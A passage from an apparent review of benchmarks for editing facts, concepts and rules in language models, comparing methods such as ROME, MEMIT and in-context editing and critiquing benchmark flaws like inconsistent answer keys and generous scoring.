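In one compositionality test, the question starts with Prince and the model must give a fact about his new sibling, while in the other, the question starts with the record label, so the model must first work out that it leads to Prince.

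Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata and wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. The paper's abstract gives the dataset's size as 5,000 edits, but the subsets the paper lists add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are real facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022, 1,000 are false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 are false facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They made each false fact by replacing the true object with another of the same type, such as London for Paris as the capital of France. The subsets average between 19 and 27 test questions per edit.

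The researchers counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and a test question only if the model could already supply the facts needed to answer it. Before asking about someone's new siblings, for instance, they checked that the model could name the children of the new parent. Without these checks, a wrong answer might only mean that the edit had failed or that the model had no information about the people involved. For GPT-2 XL, about 850 of the 2,000 recent edits passed, along with only 29% of their test questions.

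Even after filtering, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had average scores between 38% and 66%. Scores differed widely between criteria. Subject aliasing was easy, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting, probably because it is close to rewording. The table gives GPT-2 XL's scores on four harder criteria, averaged over the three subsets.

| GPT-2 XL, % correct | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
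|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

The last column is the most surprising, because these answers should have stayed the same. The model answered these questions correctly before the edit, but after one fact about a subject was changed, it got more than 60% of the questions about that subject's other facts wrong. CounterFact misses this damage because its locality questions are about neighbouring subjects. For ROME, a likely explanation is that a question about Prince's mother produces much the same key as one about his siblings, and so retrieves the same edited value.

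Popular subjects were harder on one measure, logical generalisation, where ROME scored 5.5% in GPT-J, compared with 53.8% on random subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject has more consequences because the model has learned more facts connected with it. They call the number of affected facts the edit's severity. Moving the city of Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also moves the Colosseum and changes the language people speak in the city.

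Model size helped. ROME's average rose as Cohen and colleagues went from a GPT-2 with 345 million weights up to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

### In-context editing and the kinds of failure

In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", scored best on RippleEdits. Averaged over the subsets, it beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. In GPT-3, whose weights the researchers couldn't access, it averaged 77.7% to 90.3%, depending on the subset.

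The filter ran separately for each pairing of model and method, so the questions for ROME and in-context editing weren't exactly the same. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. In-context editing was weaker on logical generalisation, where GPT-3 scored between 31% and 69%. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA.

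Cohen and colleagues then read 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method and sorted them into three groups. The model either still gave the old answer, avoided answering with a phrase such as "a mystery", or produced a new wrong answer or unrelated text.

| Share of failures, % | Old answer | No answer | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 27 | 31 | 42 |
| GPT-2 XL, in-context | 32 | 27 | 41 |
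| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX, in-context | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5 | 45 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA, in-context | 11 | 71 | 18 |

At most a third of the failed ripple effects left the old answer in place. More often, the edit changed the model's answer to the related question without making it correct. For anyone using the model, a new wrong answer is worse than no effect, since it replaces an answer that was merely out of date with one that was never true. The abstentions are less clearly errors. If someone asks you to imagine that Prince had an extra sibling, "unknown" is a fair reply to some questions about the family.

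### Chains of two to four facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on multi-hop questions, whose answers require chaining two, three or four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The most used part of MQuAKE has 3,000 cases with invented edits, 1,000 for each chain length. Another part has 1,868 cases based on real changes, most of them with two facts in the chain.

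The results became the standard evidence that edits don't spread to the facts that follow from them. In the corrected version of the paper, GPT-J edited with MEMIT recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly, judged against the old facts. The earlier version of *MQuAKE* reports a similar drop for ROME, from 43.4% to 7.6%.

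GPT-J failed more than half of these questions before any edit, so some of its failures after an edit come from weak reasoning. But weak reasoning can't explain the drop from about 40% to 7%, since the chains are the same length before and after. In a later test on GPT-J, He and colleagues separate the possible causes further by also asking about the edited fact and the unedited fact on their own for each two-hop question. They treat the 240 cases where the edited fact comes first separately from the 359 where it comes second. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* reports that models seem to recall later facts in a chain from deeper layers, so the order may matter.

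### Two flaws in MQuAKE

MQuAKE's edits sometimes contradict its answer key. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), who did not build the benchmark, checked all 3,000 cases in *MQuAKE-Remastered*. For example, one case might change the actor Kamal Haasan's citizenship to American, while the answer to a question in another case depends on his real citizenship. If all the edits are applied together, a model that has learned them perfectly will get the second question wrong. With all 3,000 cases edited at once, 998 contained a conflict of this general kind. Outright contradictions between edits were rare. The benchmark made both Nintendo and Fiat the maker of the Ford Mustang, but this affected only three cases.

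Another 672 cases had incomplete questions. In one case, the question should have asked for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings asked for Mohler's own religion, so an edit to his employer could not affect the answer.

How much these errors matter depends on the method and on how many edits it makes at once. No conflicts arise when each case is edited and tested separately. With 1,000 edited cases, Zhong and colleagues compared two methods that store edited facts outside the model. MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original data and 14.6% on the corrected data, while their own method, GWalk, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, so correcting the data roughly doubled the gap between the two methods.

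MQuAKE's scoring errs in the other direction, because each case has three phrasings of the same question and counts as correct if the model gets any one of them right. Simon and Ewetz report accuracy both by case and by individual question in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*. On the real-world changes, GPT-J with an editor called PokeMQA got 59.4% of cases right but 31.0% of individual questions, which is the rate a user who asks once should expect. If success on each phrasing were independent, 31% per question would produce 1 − 0.69³, or about 67% per case, so the reported 59.4% is roughly what generous counting would give.

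A model can also reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduces a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. The score works only for methods that break the question into steps and write down each answer, which ROME and MEMIT don't do.

### Questions with several right answers

Newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to how people use facts. In MQuAKE, each step has one answer, and each edit replaces one object with another. But a film has many actors, and a company can gain one director while losing another. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) has 11,924 questions built around relations like these, also drawn from Wikidata.

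One test question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. The database lists Los Angeles for *Christine*, and San Francisco and Los Angeles for *Pacific Heights*, so the answer is Los Angeles. The edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations for *Christine*. To answer correctly after the edit, the model has to find both lists and keep the locations they share, which are San Francisco and Los Angeles. Most of the questions need three such steps, and 9,697 of them involve only one edit.

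The score averages how many newly correct names the model adds and how many names it keeps that were correct both before and after the edit. The table shows the scores when Cheng and colleagues made one edit at a time. They couldn't use ROME or MEMIT on the two OpenAI models, whose weights are not public.

| CompKE, one edit, % | ROME | MEMIT | MeLLo | PokeMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3 | 22.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
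| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 19.1 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | – | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 23.6 | 39.5 |

The paper's abstract credits the 39.5% on GPT-4o-mini to MeLLo, but the results table credits it to PokeMQA.

On the smallest model, both weight editors seem to do far better than the methods that store facts outside the weights. Cheng and colleagues examined individual answers and found that much of this lead was spurious. After an edit with MEMIT, the small model repeated the new information in response to almost any related question. The score counts new names, so this repetition raises it whenever the new name happens to belong in the answer. Neither of their measures penalizes names that the edit should have removed. The outside-memory methods were held back because they need a model that can follow long instructions and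 split a question into steps, which a model with 3 billion weights does badly.

The averages also don't show how little of the new information Llama-3.1-8B learned. After one MEMIT edit, it kept 33.2% of the names that should have stayed but added only 4.9% of the new ones. After 3,000 edits, the figures were almost the same, at 29.2% and 5.0%. If the editor were working properly, the number of edits would probably make more difference, so the edits may have had little effect on the model from the start. ROME's average on the same model fell from 16.1% to 0.6%.

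### A wider range of facts

Most of these benchmarks draw on a few dozen relations. MQuAKE and CompKE each use 37. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2,400, selected from all of Wikidata. It has 311,000 entries from 25 fields, such as chemistry, civil engineering and art.

Chen and colleagues generate the questions by a random walk. A program starts from the edited triple and adds neighbouring facts to form a chain, then picks one item in the chain as the answer and turns the rest into a question. The question tests whether the edit carries over if the chain contains the whole edited triple, and tests locality if it contains only part of the triple or none of it. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then puts each chain into ordinary English. For example, a walk that starts from the fact that the Alkali meteorite was found in Nevada can lead to a question about the lowest temperature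 ever recorded in the place where the meteorite was found.

A single chain can combine several difficulties that RippleEdits tests separately, such as an alias, a reversed relation and an extra step. Chen and colleagues found that most editors did worse on such combinations. Their overall figure, which they call generality, is broader than generalisation in the usual sense because it covers these consequences as well as rewording. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

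| UniEdit, Llama-3.1-8B, % | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| In-context editing | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

UniEdit's edits are entries from Wikidata, not invented falsehoods, so the model can answer many questions correctly before any editing. ROME's 51.4% is no improvement on the unedited model's score in the first row, and AlphaEdit added only about three points. On the older GPT-J, ROME did better, raising generality from 33.0% to 45.3%.

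GRACE shows the same pattern most clearly. Its lookup table corrects the answer to the edited prompt almost every time, but leaves nearly all other answers unchanged, including those that should follow from the edit. Plain fine-tuning, which did badly on locality in CounterFact, beat ROME and AlphaEdit on generality here and lost only a few points of locality.

In-context editing scored highest, as it had on RippleEdits, followed by SERAC, which stores the edits and has a second model answer questions about them. Both had an advantage, because the in-context method was given worked examples of how to apply an edit and SERAC had trained on questions of the same kind. When Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on a single field, its generality fell considerably. Both methods also had the lowest locality scores of these editors, apparently because they sometimes applied edits to unrelated questions.

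### Questions written from mined rules

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) tests edits to single facts, as all the other studies do, and uses logical rules only to write the test questions.

They begin with facts from existing benchmarks and look up the people and things involved in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. A program called AMIE3 then searches this data for regularities, such as

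spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

Under one rule, if X is married to Y and X is a citizen of Z, then Y has the nationality of Z. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, this rule leads to the question "What is the nationality of Valerie Hobson's husband?" with "Australian" as the answer. A language model writes the final questions from the rules and the related facts. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for each relation by hand, which this method makes unnecessary.

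Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-2 with questions based on 831 prompts from the MLaKE benchmark and 961 from MQuAKE. They report a gap of up to 24% between edited and entailed knowledge. The largest gap was in GPT-2 Large after fine-tuning on the MLaKE edits, which scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the entailed ones. These are F1 scores, which measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the expected answer. ROME had a smaller gap in GPT-2 Medium, with scores of 16.4 on edited facts and 8.7 on entailed ones.

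These figures are weak evidence about ripple effects. The best score on the edited facts was below 25, so most of the edits hadn't produced the expected answer, and there was no filter to remove them. On the MQuAKE edits, none of the fine-tuned or ROME-edited models gave an exact match on the edited facts. A third editor, Knowledge Neurons, which changes the few neurons most strongly linked to a fact, had the opposite pattern, scoring 1.3 on the edited MLaKE facts and 14.3 on the entailed ones in GPT-2 XL. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that it generalises well. But a model can hardly work out the consequences of a fact it hasn't learned, so a simpler explanation is that many of the "entailed" questions don't depend on the edit.

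The sample questions support this reading. One asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, with "author" as the answer, and is based on a rule linking two pages that share a thumbnail picture. Another asks where Sagan studied and wrongly gives Cornell University, where he taught, instead of the University of Chicago. Mining rules automatically makes a benchmark easy to extend, but someone still has to check that the rules make sense.

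### Answer keys, templates and model size

Even careful answer keys contain judgements that a reasonable person could dispute. The rule that spouses share a nationality is at best a tendency, because many couples have different nationalities. If new information should change as few existing beliefs as possible, someone who learns that Valerie Hobson was Australian should still believe that her husband was British, but the benchmark would mark a model wrong for that answer.

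RippleEdits has the same problem with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that this edit shouldn't affect. But one of the logical rules they give as examples is that siblings have the same mother, which would make Nicholas's mother Prince's mother. One could also conclude that Prince's mother had another child, or that the two are half-siblings. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of their questions by hand and found all of them meaningful, but they didn't check whether the answers had to follow from the edit. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

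Disputes of this kind can explain only some of the failures, because some consequences are clear. Prince's full name refers to the same man whatever one thinks about his family, siblinghood is symmetric, and there is little room for argument over the spouse of a new prime minister. A useful benchmark could report such clear cases separately from consequences that are merely likely, but these five don't separate them in their main results.

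Fixed templates create a different risk, because when a benchmark uses only 37 relations, a method can become good at those relations without becoming good at following consequences. Zhong and colleagues note that PokeMQA trained some of its parts on the 6,218 MQuAKE cases outside the usual test set, which share the test set's relations. They do not establish how much this helped. ROME and MEMIT involve no such training, and UniEdit's wider range of relations makes such training harder to benefit from.

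The biggest limit on applying these results to current AI is the models tested. The largest one whose weights these researchers edited was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Models of 2026 are far better at reasoning through several steps, and many write out their reasoning before answering. Writing out its reasoning might help an edited model, because it could state the new fact first and then work out the consequences. It might also bring back the old fact, if the model recalled it using weights that the edit hadn't changed. ROME worked better in larger models, which gives some reason for optimism, but those models were all from 2023 or earlier.

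The results most relevant to editing rules come from the tests that required the least of the editing method. The rule that siblinghood runs both ways stayed the same and the model had learned the new fact, yet GPT-2 XL edited with ROME still answered only about a quarter of the logical questions correctly. Changing "all birds can fly" would require more, since the editor would have to change the rule itself and then apply the change to every species it covers.

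## Tests on categories and concepts

Someone who learns that a korat is a kind of cat can infer that it is a mammal and has claws without ever having seen one. If changing a subject's category in a language model also updated its properties, one edit would replace dozens. Researchers have tested this by moving a single subject into another category and by changing the definition of a category, which should affect all of its members. Changing a definition is closer to editing a rule such as "all birds can fly".

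### When a cobra becomes a dog

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark written by hand, with 41 categories, four subjects in each, and 183 properties. The categories fall into six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. The benchmark's 976 edits move every subject into every other category in its group, so one edit turns a cobra into a dog and another turns it into a bee.

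The edit states only the new category, and multiple-choice questions then test the properties that come with it. After the edit "A Siamese is a kind of dog", the model has to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is" with "bark" rather than "chirp", "meow" or "moo".

The main score, consistency, covers only properties that the new category has and the old one lacks, such as barking. A separate score, invariance, covers properties that both categories share. A Siamese has four legs whether it is a cat or a dog, so a model can correctly answer how many legs it has without any edit. The table gives the proportion of correct answers for Llama-2 7B and for a group of people who answered the same kind of question.

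| TAXI | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context editing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category recalled | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Random guessing would score roughly 0.25. The unedited model scores below that because it usually picks the old property, which is one of the options. Fine-tuning raised consistency from 0.14 to 0.23, which is still no better than guessing. The fine-tuning may have weakened the link between Siamese cats and meowing without creating a link to barking.

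ROME and in-context editing did better than chance, so some properties changed with the category. ROME's score includes edits that failed. If consistency stayed at the unedited 0.14 for those, the successful edits would average about 0.51, slightly above in-context editing. On this test, putting the new category in the prompt therefore had little or no advantage over changing the weights.

Rarer subjects were slightly easier to edit. Each category has two typical subjects, such as the Labrador, and two atypical ones, such as the Pekingese. The typical names appear about ten times as often in a large sample of training text. ROME's consistency was 0.45 for atypical subjects and 0.40 for typical ones, probably because far more training sentences describe a Labrador as a dog, which leaves more for the edit to override. But the unedited model already showed a difference of 0.02, and the difference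 with in-context editing was only 0.01, so the effect is small.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

The human score comes from 19 adults in the United States, who each answered 100 questions. They agreed with the answer key 86.8% of the time, and the best scorer got 95 right. This shows that the questions make sense, and most benchmarks of ripple effects lack such evidence.

The comparison probably favors people, though, because they were told the rule and the model had to guess it. People were told that a subject takes on the properties of its new category, with the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and so has scales and swims. The in-context editor only added a line such as "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog" to the question.

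Under TAXI's inheritance rule, a model edited to treat a cobra as a dog must also give the cobra legs. Concluding that some dogs have no legs counts as an error, though a person told that a cobra is a dog might reasonably conclude this. The rule also allows no exceptions within a category, so a cobra that becomes a bird must be able to fly.

The property lists have gaps. The lists for dogs and cows include "is a mammal", but the list for cats doesn't. If the scoring follows the lists literally, "is a mammal" counts as a new property when an edit turns a Siamese into a dog, and even an unedited model can get it right.

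Powell and colleagues also reversed the questions, asking the model to complete sentences such as "One type of cow is a". The model recalled the edit in 5% of these cases after fine-tuning and 10% after ROME, while in-context editing scored 100% on every measure. They treat the perfect score with caution because a model can reach it by repeating a name that has just appeared in the prompt. They suspect that reversed questions also explain part of in-context editing's lead on RippleEdits.

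### Changing what a concept means

*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) reports an early attempt to add a feature to an ordinary noun such as "olive" or "airplane". The edit also changed the probabilities of related features, which suggests that it did more than make the model repeat the new text.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, went further and replaced whole definitions. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts and 8,767 instances from DBpedia, with definitions from Wikidata. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with that of another. For example, "publisher" no longer means a company that prints and distributes books or other media. The new definition comes from the same broad class as the old one in half of the tests and from a different class in the other half.

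To find out whether the edit reaches the instances, they ask the model before and after the edit whether, say, Victoria University Press belongs to the category "publisher". Two worked examples in the prompt show it how to answer yes or no. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the score for each instance is:

Instance Change = answer before − answer after

An instance scores 1 if the model stops placing it in the category after the edit, 0 if the answer stays the same, and −1 if the model starts placing it there, so the average can be negative. GPT-J averaged −18.1% with the new definition in its prompt, because it accepted some instances that it had failed to recognise before the edit.

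The table compares this score with reliability for definitions from the same broad class. All figures are percentages.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat, reliability | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Instance Change | Mistral-7B, reliability | Mistral-7B, Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 95.2 | 16.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 0.4 |

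Fine-tuning taught Mistral-7B every new definition, as measured by reliability, but removed no instance from any category. Reliability checks one token at a time and supplies the correct text up to that point, so a model can pass and still write something else when it generates text freely. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the definitions that the edited Llama model wrote freely. After fine-tuning, 366 of the 452 were closer to the new definition and 71 were closer to the old one. So the model could usually write out the new definition of "publisher" while still classing the same companies as publishers.

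The prompt method's low score is odd, since in-context editing usually does well on tests of ripple effects. The wording may be the cause, because the prompt gave the new definition without an instruction to imagine that it was true, and the worked examples that followed used categories in their ordinary sense.

Small differences in this table mean little. Every Instance Change score is a multiple of 1/452, which suggests that the test used one instance for each of the 452 concepts rather than all 8,767 instances. With a sample that small, the two-point gap between ROME and MEMIT on Llama could easily be due to chance, but the gap between ROME and fine-tuning is too large for that.

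### Does each instance have a right answer?

One of ConceptEdit's 452 edits redefines "military person" as "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". The listed instances include Earle Wheeler, an American general, which raises the question of whether he is still a military person after the edit.

If the edit changes the meaning of "military person" to "jockey", Wheeler is no longer a military person, though nothing about him has changed. But the edited sentence could also be a surprising claim about soldiers. In that case he is still a military person, and we should conclude that he rode racehorses. Instance Change counts only the first reading as correct, but the edit doesn't specify which reading is intended. This ambiguity is an example of what Hase and colleagues complain about, that researchers haven't properly defined what a model edit should do.

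Even on the first reading, some answers depend on biography, since a cavalry officer might also have been a jockey. This problem disappears when the new definition comes from a different class. ConceptEdit's other edit to "military person" gives it the definition of a settlement, which no soldier could fit. Overlapping definitions don't seem to explain the low scores, because edits without the overlap do little better. On Llama, ROME scored 34.5% with definitions from a different class and 32.7% with definitions from the same class, and fine-tuning stayed below 1% on both.

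The data also contain errors. The instances of "military person" include the 27th Indiana Infantry Regiment and a civil war in the Central African Republic. Another instance is listed only as "Joe McCarthy", though the source data specified a Canadian air force officer. Wang and colleagues ask each model about the instances first, which should remove some of these cases.

A bigger limitation is that real concepts rarely change this way. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, only Pluto lost its place. A good editor would have to remove Pluto from the category and keep the other eight planets. Instance Change can't test for this, because an editor that empties the category gets the highest score.

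### Who joins the category?

If an edit redefines "island" as an American football player, the model should then classify football players as islands. ConceptEdit does not test this. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps ConceptEdit's 452 concepts and adds questions about new members and about relations between concepts. The questions for the "island" edit are as follows.

| What the question tests | Question | Right answer after the edit |
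|---|---|---|
| Old members | Is Saba Island an island? | No |
| New members | Is the football player Adam Bisnowaty an island? | Yes |
| Unrelated members | Is Salyut 6 a space station? | Yes, as before |
| Broader class | Does "island" belong to the class "species"? | Yes, since DBpedia puts people there |
| Comparison | Do "island" and "American football player" share a broader class? | Yes |

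Niu and colleagues tested the usual editors and their own, MICE. MICE looks up edited definitions in a separate store and adds them to the prompt. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with definitions from a different class. The last column averages the scores for old and new members.

| RelEdit, % correct | Reliability | Old members | New members | Broader class | Comparison | Old and new, average |
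|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| MEND | 93.8 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 31.6 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 43.8 | 12.0 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 40.5 | 20.4 | 51.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Definition in the prompt | 88.9 | 6.2 | 30.3 | 79.4 | 93.4 | 18.3 |
| MICE | 91.4 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 75.3 | 94.5 | 24.8 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that MICE gets the best scores on the benchmark, and it does in several columns. But each column is hard to interpret on its own because most of the right answers are "yes". A model that always output "yes" would score 100% on new members, broader classes and comparisons, and 0% on old members. GPT-2 XL came close to this after editing with MEND, scoring 98.2% on new members and 0.2% on old ones.

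Averaging old and new members corrects for this, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On Llama, every method scores well below 50%, so the model mostly kept its old classification. The best average in the main results is about 58%, for MICE on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. An editor that fully changed a concept's membership would score 100%.

Edited models answered questions about a concept's broader class more accurately when the new definition came from the same class. On Mistral-7B, four of the methods averaged 91.1% with definitions from the same class and 77.7% with definitions from a different class. Niu and colleagues suggest that similar concepts lie close together inside the model, so an edit spreads more easily between them. A simpler explanation is that the right answer doesn't change. If "military person" is given the definition of "jockey", it is still a kind of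 person, so a model that ignored the edit would be correct.

Larger models didn't reliably do better. With ROME on Qwen2 and definitions from the same class, the score on old members fell from 30.3% at 0.5 billion weights to 18.8% at 7 billion. With the definition in the prompt, Baichuan2's score on old members rose from 4.9% at 7 billion weights to 34.3% at 13 billion, but mainly because the larger model answered "no" more often. Its score on new members fell from 72.8% to 31.0%.

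Niu and colleagues leave out questions such as how the definition of a car should change if someone redefines "wheel", because they know of no accepted rule for answering them. They also leave out words with several meanings, because current editing methods overwrite the original meaning.

### Many concept edits in a row

The tests described so far restore the original model after each edit. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead let the edits build up in one copy of Llama-2 7B. Concept edits succeeded less often than the same number of fact edits and degraded the model faster. After 100 edits, ROME still did fairly well on facts but very badly on concepts.

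The PRUNE method limits the damage that accumulates over successive edits. A weight matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the condition number. When it is high, small disturbances can have large effects. In sequential editing, the largest singular value keeps growing while the smallest hardly changes. PRUNE adds up all the updates and uses a logarithm to shrink any singular value of the sum that exceeds the largest one in the original matrix.

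The table shows ROME's results on ConceptEdit with and without PRUNE. The inference column shows how well the model can tell whether one sentence follows from another.

| Concept edits | ROME: reliability | ROME: Instance Change | ROME: inference | With PRUNE: reliability | With PRUNE: Instance Change | With PRUNE: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2 | 25 | 24.7 | 75.7 | 25 | 63.5 |
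| 50 | 55.4 | 12 | 0.7 | 56.5 | 8 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 28.3 | 10 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 20 | 53.2 |
| 200 | 10.1 | −9.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 32 | 46.2 |

The inference test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. Instance Change is hard to interpret in a model this badly damaged, and the early figures are based on very few cases (25% of 20 edits is five). PRUNE clearly helps, but reliability still falls by more than half between 20 and 200 edits.

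Ma and colleagues conclude that concepts are harder to edit than facts because they are more abstract. Concept edits may also be harder because they have to store more text. ConceptEdit's definitions average 13 tokens, while most answers in the fact benchmarks are a name or a short phrase. Separating the two explanations would require comparing facts and definitions of equal length.

### Have newer editors and models closed the gap?

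Newer editors handle long runs of concept edits much better than ROME, but they still do worse on concepts than on facts. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSE, which multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to it. This rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so the weight matrix's condition number does not change, however many edits follow. The table gives reliability after 4,000 successive edits, where the concept edits use definitions from a different class.

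| Reliability, % | Llama 3 8B, facts | Llama 3 8B, concepts | Qwen2.5 7B, facts | Qwen2.5 7B, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PRUNE | 78.9 | 63.0 | 81.2 | 67.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 70.1 | 95.2 | 73.5 |
| MOSE | 98.9 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 80.1 |

MOSE scores highest on both facts and concepts, but the gap between its two scores is about 20 points, the same as AlphaEdit's. ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so a run of 4,000 edits must have repeated some or drawn on extra ones, which makes the concept scores harder to compare with earlier work. The main results show that a model can retain thousands of new definitions fairly well, but they leave out Instance Change, so they don't show whether any instance changed category.

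Model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to edit 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They arranged knowledge in economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts at the top to specific cases at the bottom, and made edits at each level. Edits near the top were more likely to change related knowledge that should have stayed the same, and the most they could achieve was lower. Wang and colleagues had found only a slight advantage for concepts at the bottom of the hierarchy, but they measured whether the model could write the new definition, which is weak evidence of how far an edit spreads.

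A training experiment may help explain why categories are hard to change. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with made-up names and grouped them only by shared properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The models learned the grouping without anyone stating it. When the text gave one entity a new property, the models also raised the probability of that property for its closest relative, and by more than for properties of distant entities.

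Sobotka and colleagues then regrouped the same entities and continued training. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but they learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old one. So an existing category interfered even with ordinary training, which changes all the weights and repeats the evidence thousands of times. ROME has to replace the category with a single edit to one matrix.

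With the same amount of training data, larger models extended properties within a category less than smaller ones did. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so rely less on categories. If the same holds for real categories, an edit to a category might spread less in a larger model. But their taxonomy was tiny and had no exceptions, and they didn't test any editing methods.

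A few examples in the prompt overrode a grouping that the 1-billion-weight models had learned in training. This fits in-context editing's lead on TAXI better than its poor results on ConceptEdit, where the prompt gave a new definition but no examples of instances that now belonged to the category.

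## Tests on general rules

The concept tests changed a definition and then checked which things the model still placed under it. Tests on rules change a penalty, a formula or a step of reasoning, and then check the model's answers about particular cases, such as one driver or one pair of numbers. These rule tests come closest to editing "all birds can fly".

Two unrelated benchmarks are named RuleEdit. Zhou, Ren and colleagues built one from legal, medical and historical statements (*RuleEdit*, 2025). Jizhi Zhang and colleagues built the other in 2026 from 80 geometry rules, and another group has since extended it to 200 rules in mathematics and physics.

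### One penalty, many drivers

In Zhou and colleagues' main example, the rule is that a driver with a breath alcohol level between 0.20% and 0.80% loses their licence for six months and pays a $1,000 fine. A driver who tests at 0.56% is an instance, and the right answer is the same penalty. (The percentages are probably a slip for per mille, because 0.56% alcohol in the blood would usually be fatal.)

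An editor could also insert the new penalty driver by driver, but at ten cases per rule, a hundred rules would take a thousand edits. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach by using ROME to insert instances one after another into Llama-2 7B. As the edits accumulated, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 6.4%, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 97.7% to zero. The 97.7% can't be ordinary accuracy, since Meta reported about 15% for this model, but the drop is consistent with ROME's decline over successive edits in other studies. Each new case changes the same matrix again, and ROME's formula doesn't protect the earlier edits.

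The benchmark has far more rules than any other here. GPT-4o-mini helped write the legal and medical items, and three annotators checked the data.

| Domain | Rules | Instances | Example of a rule | Example of an instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 16,482 | 164,672 | Deliberately destroying valuable property brings up to three years in prison, detention or a fine | Tom destroys property worth $10,000 or more |
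| Medical | 3,186 | 17,539 | Anticoagulants prevent blood clots | What does warfarin do? |
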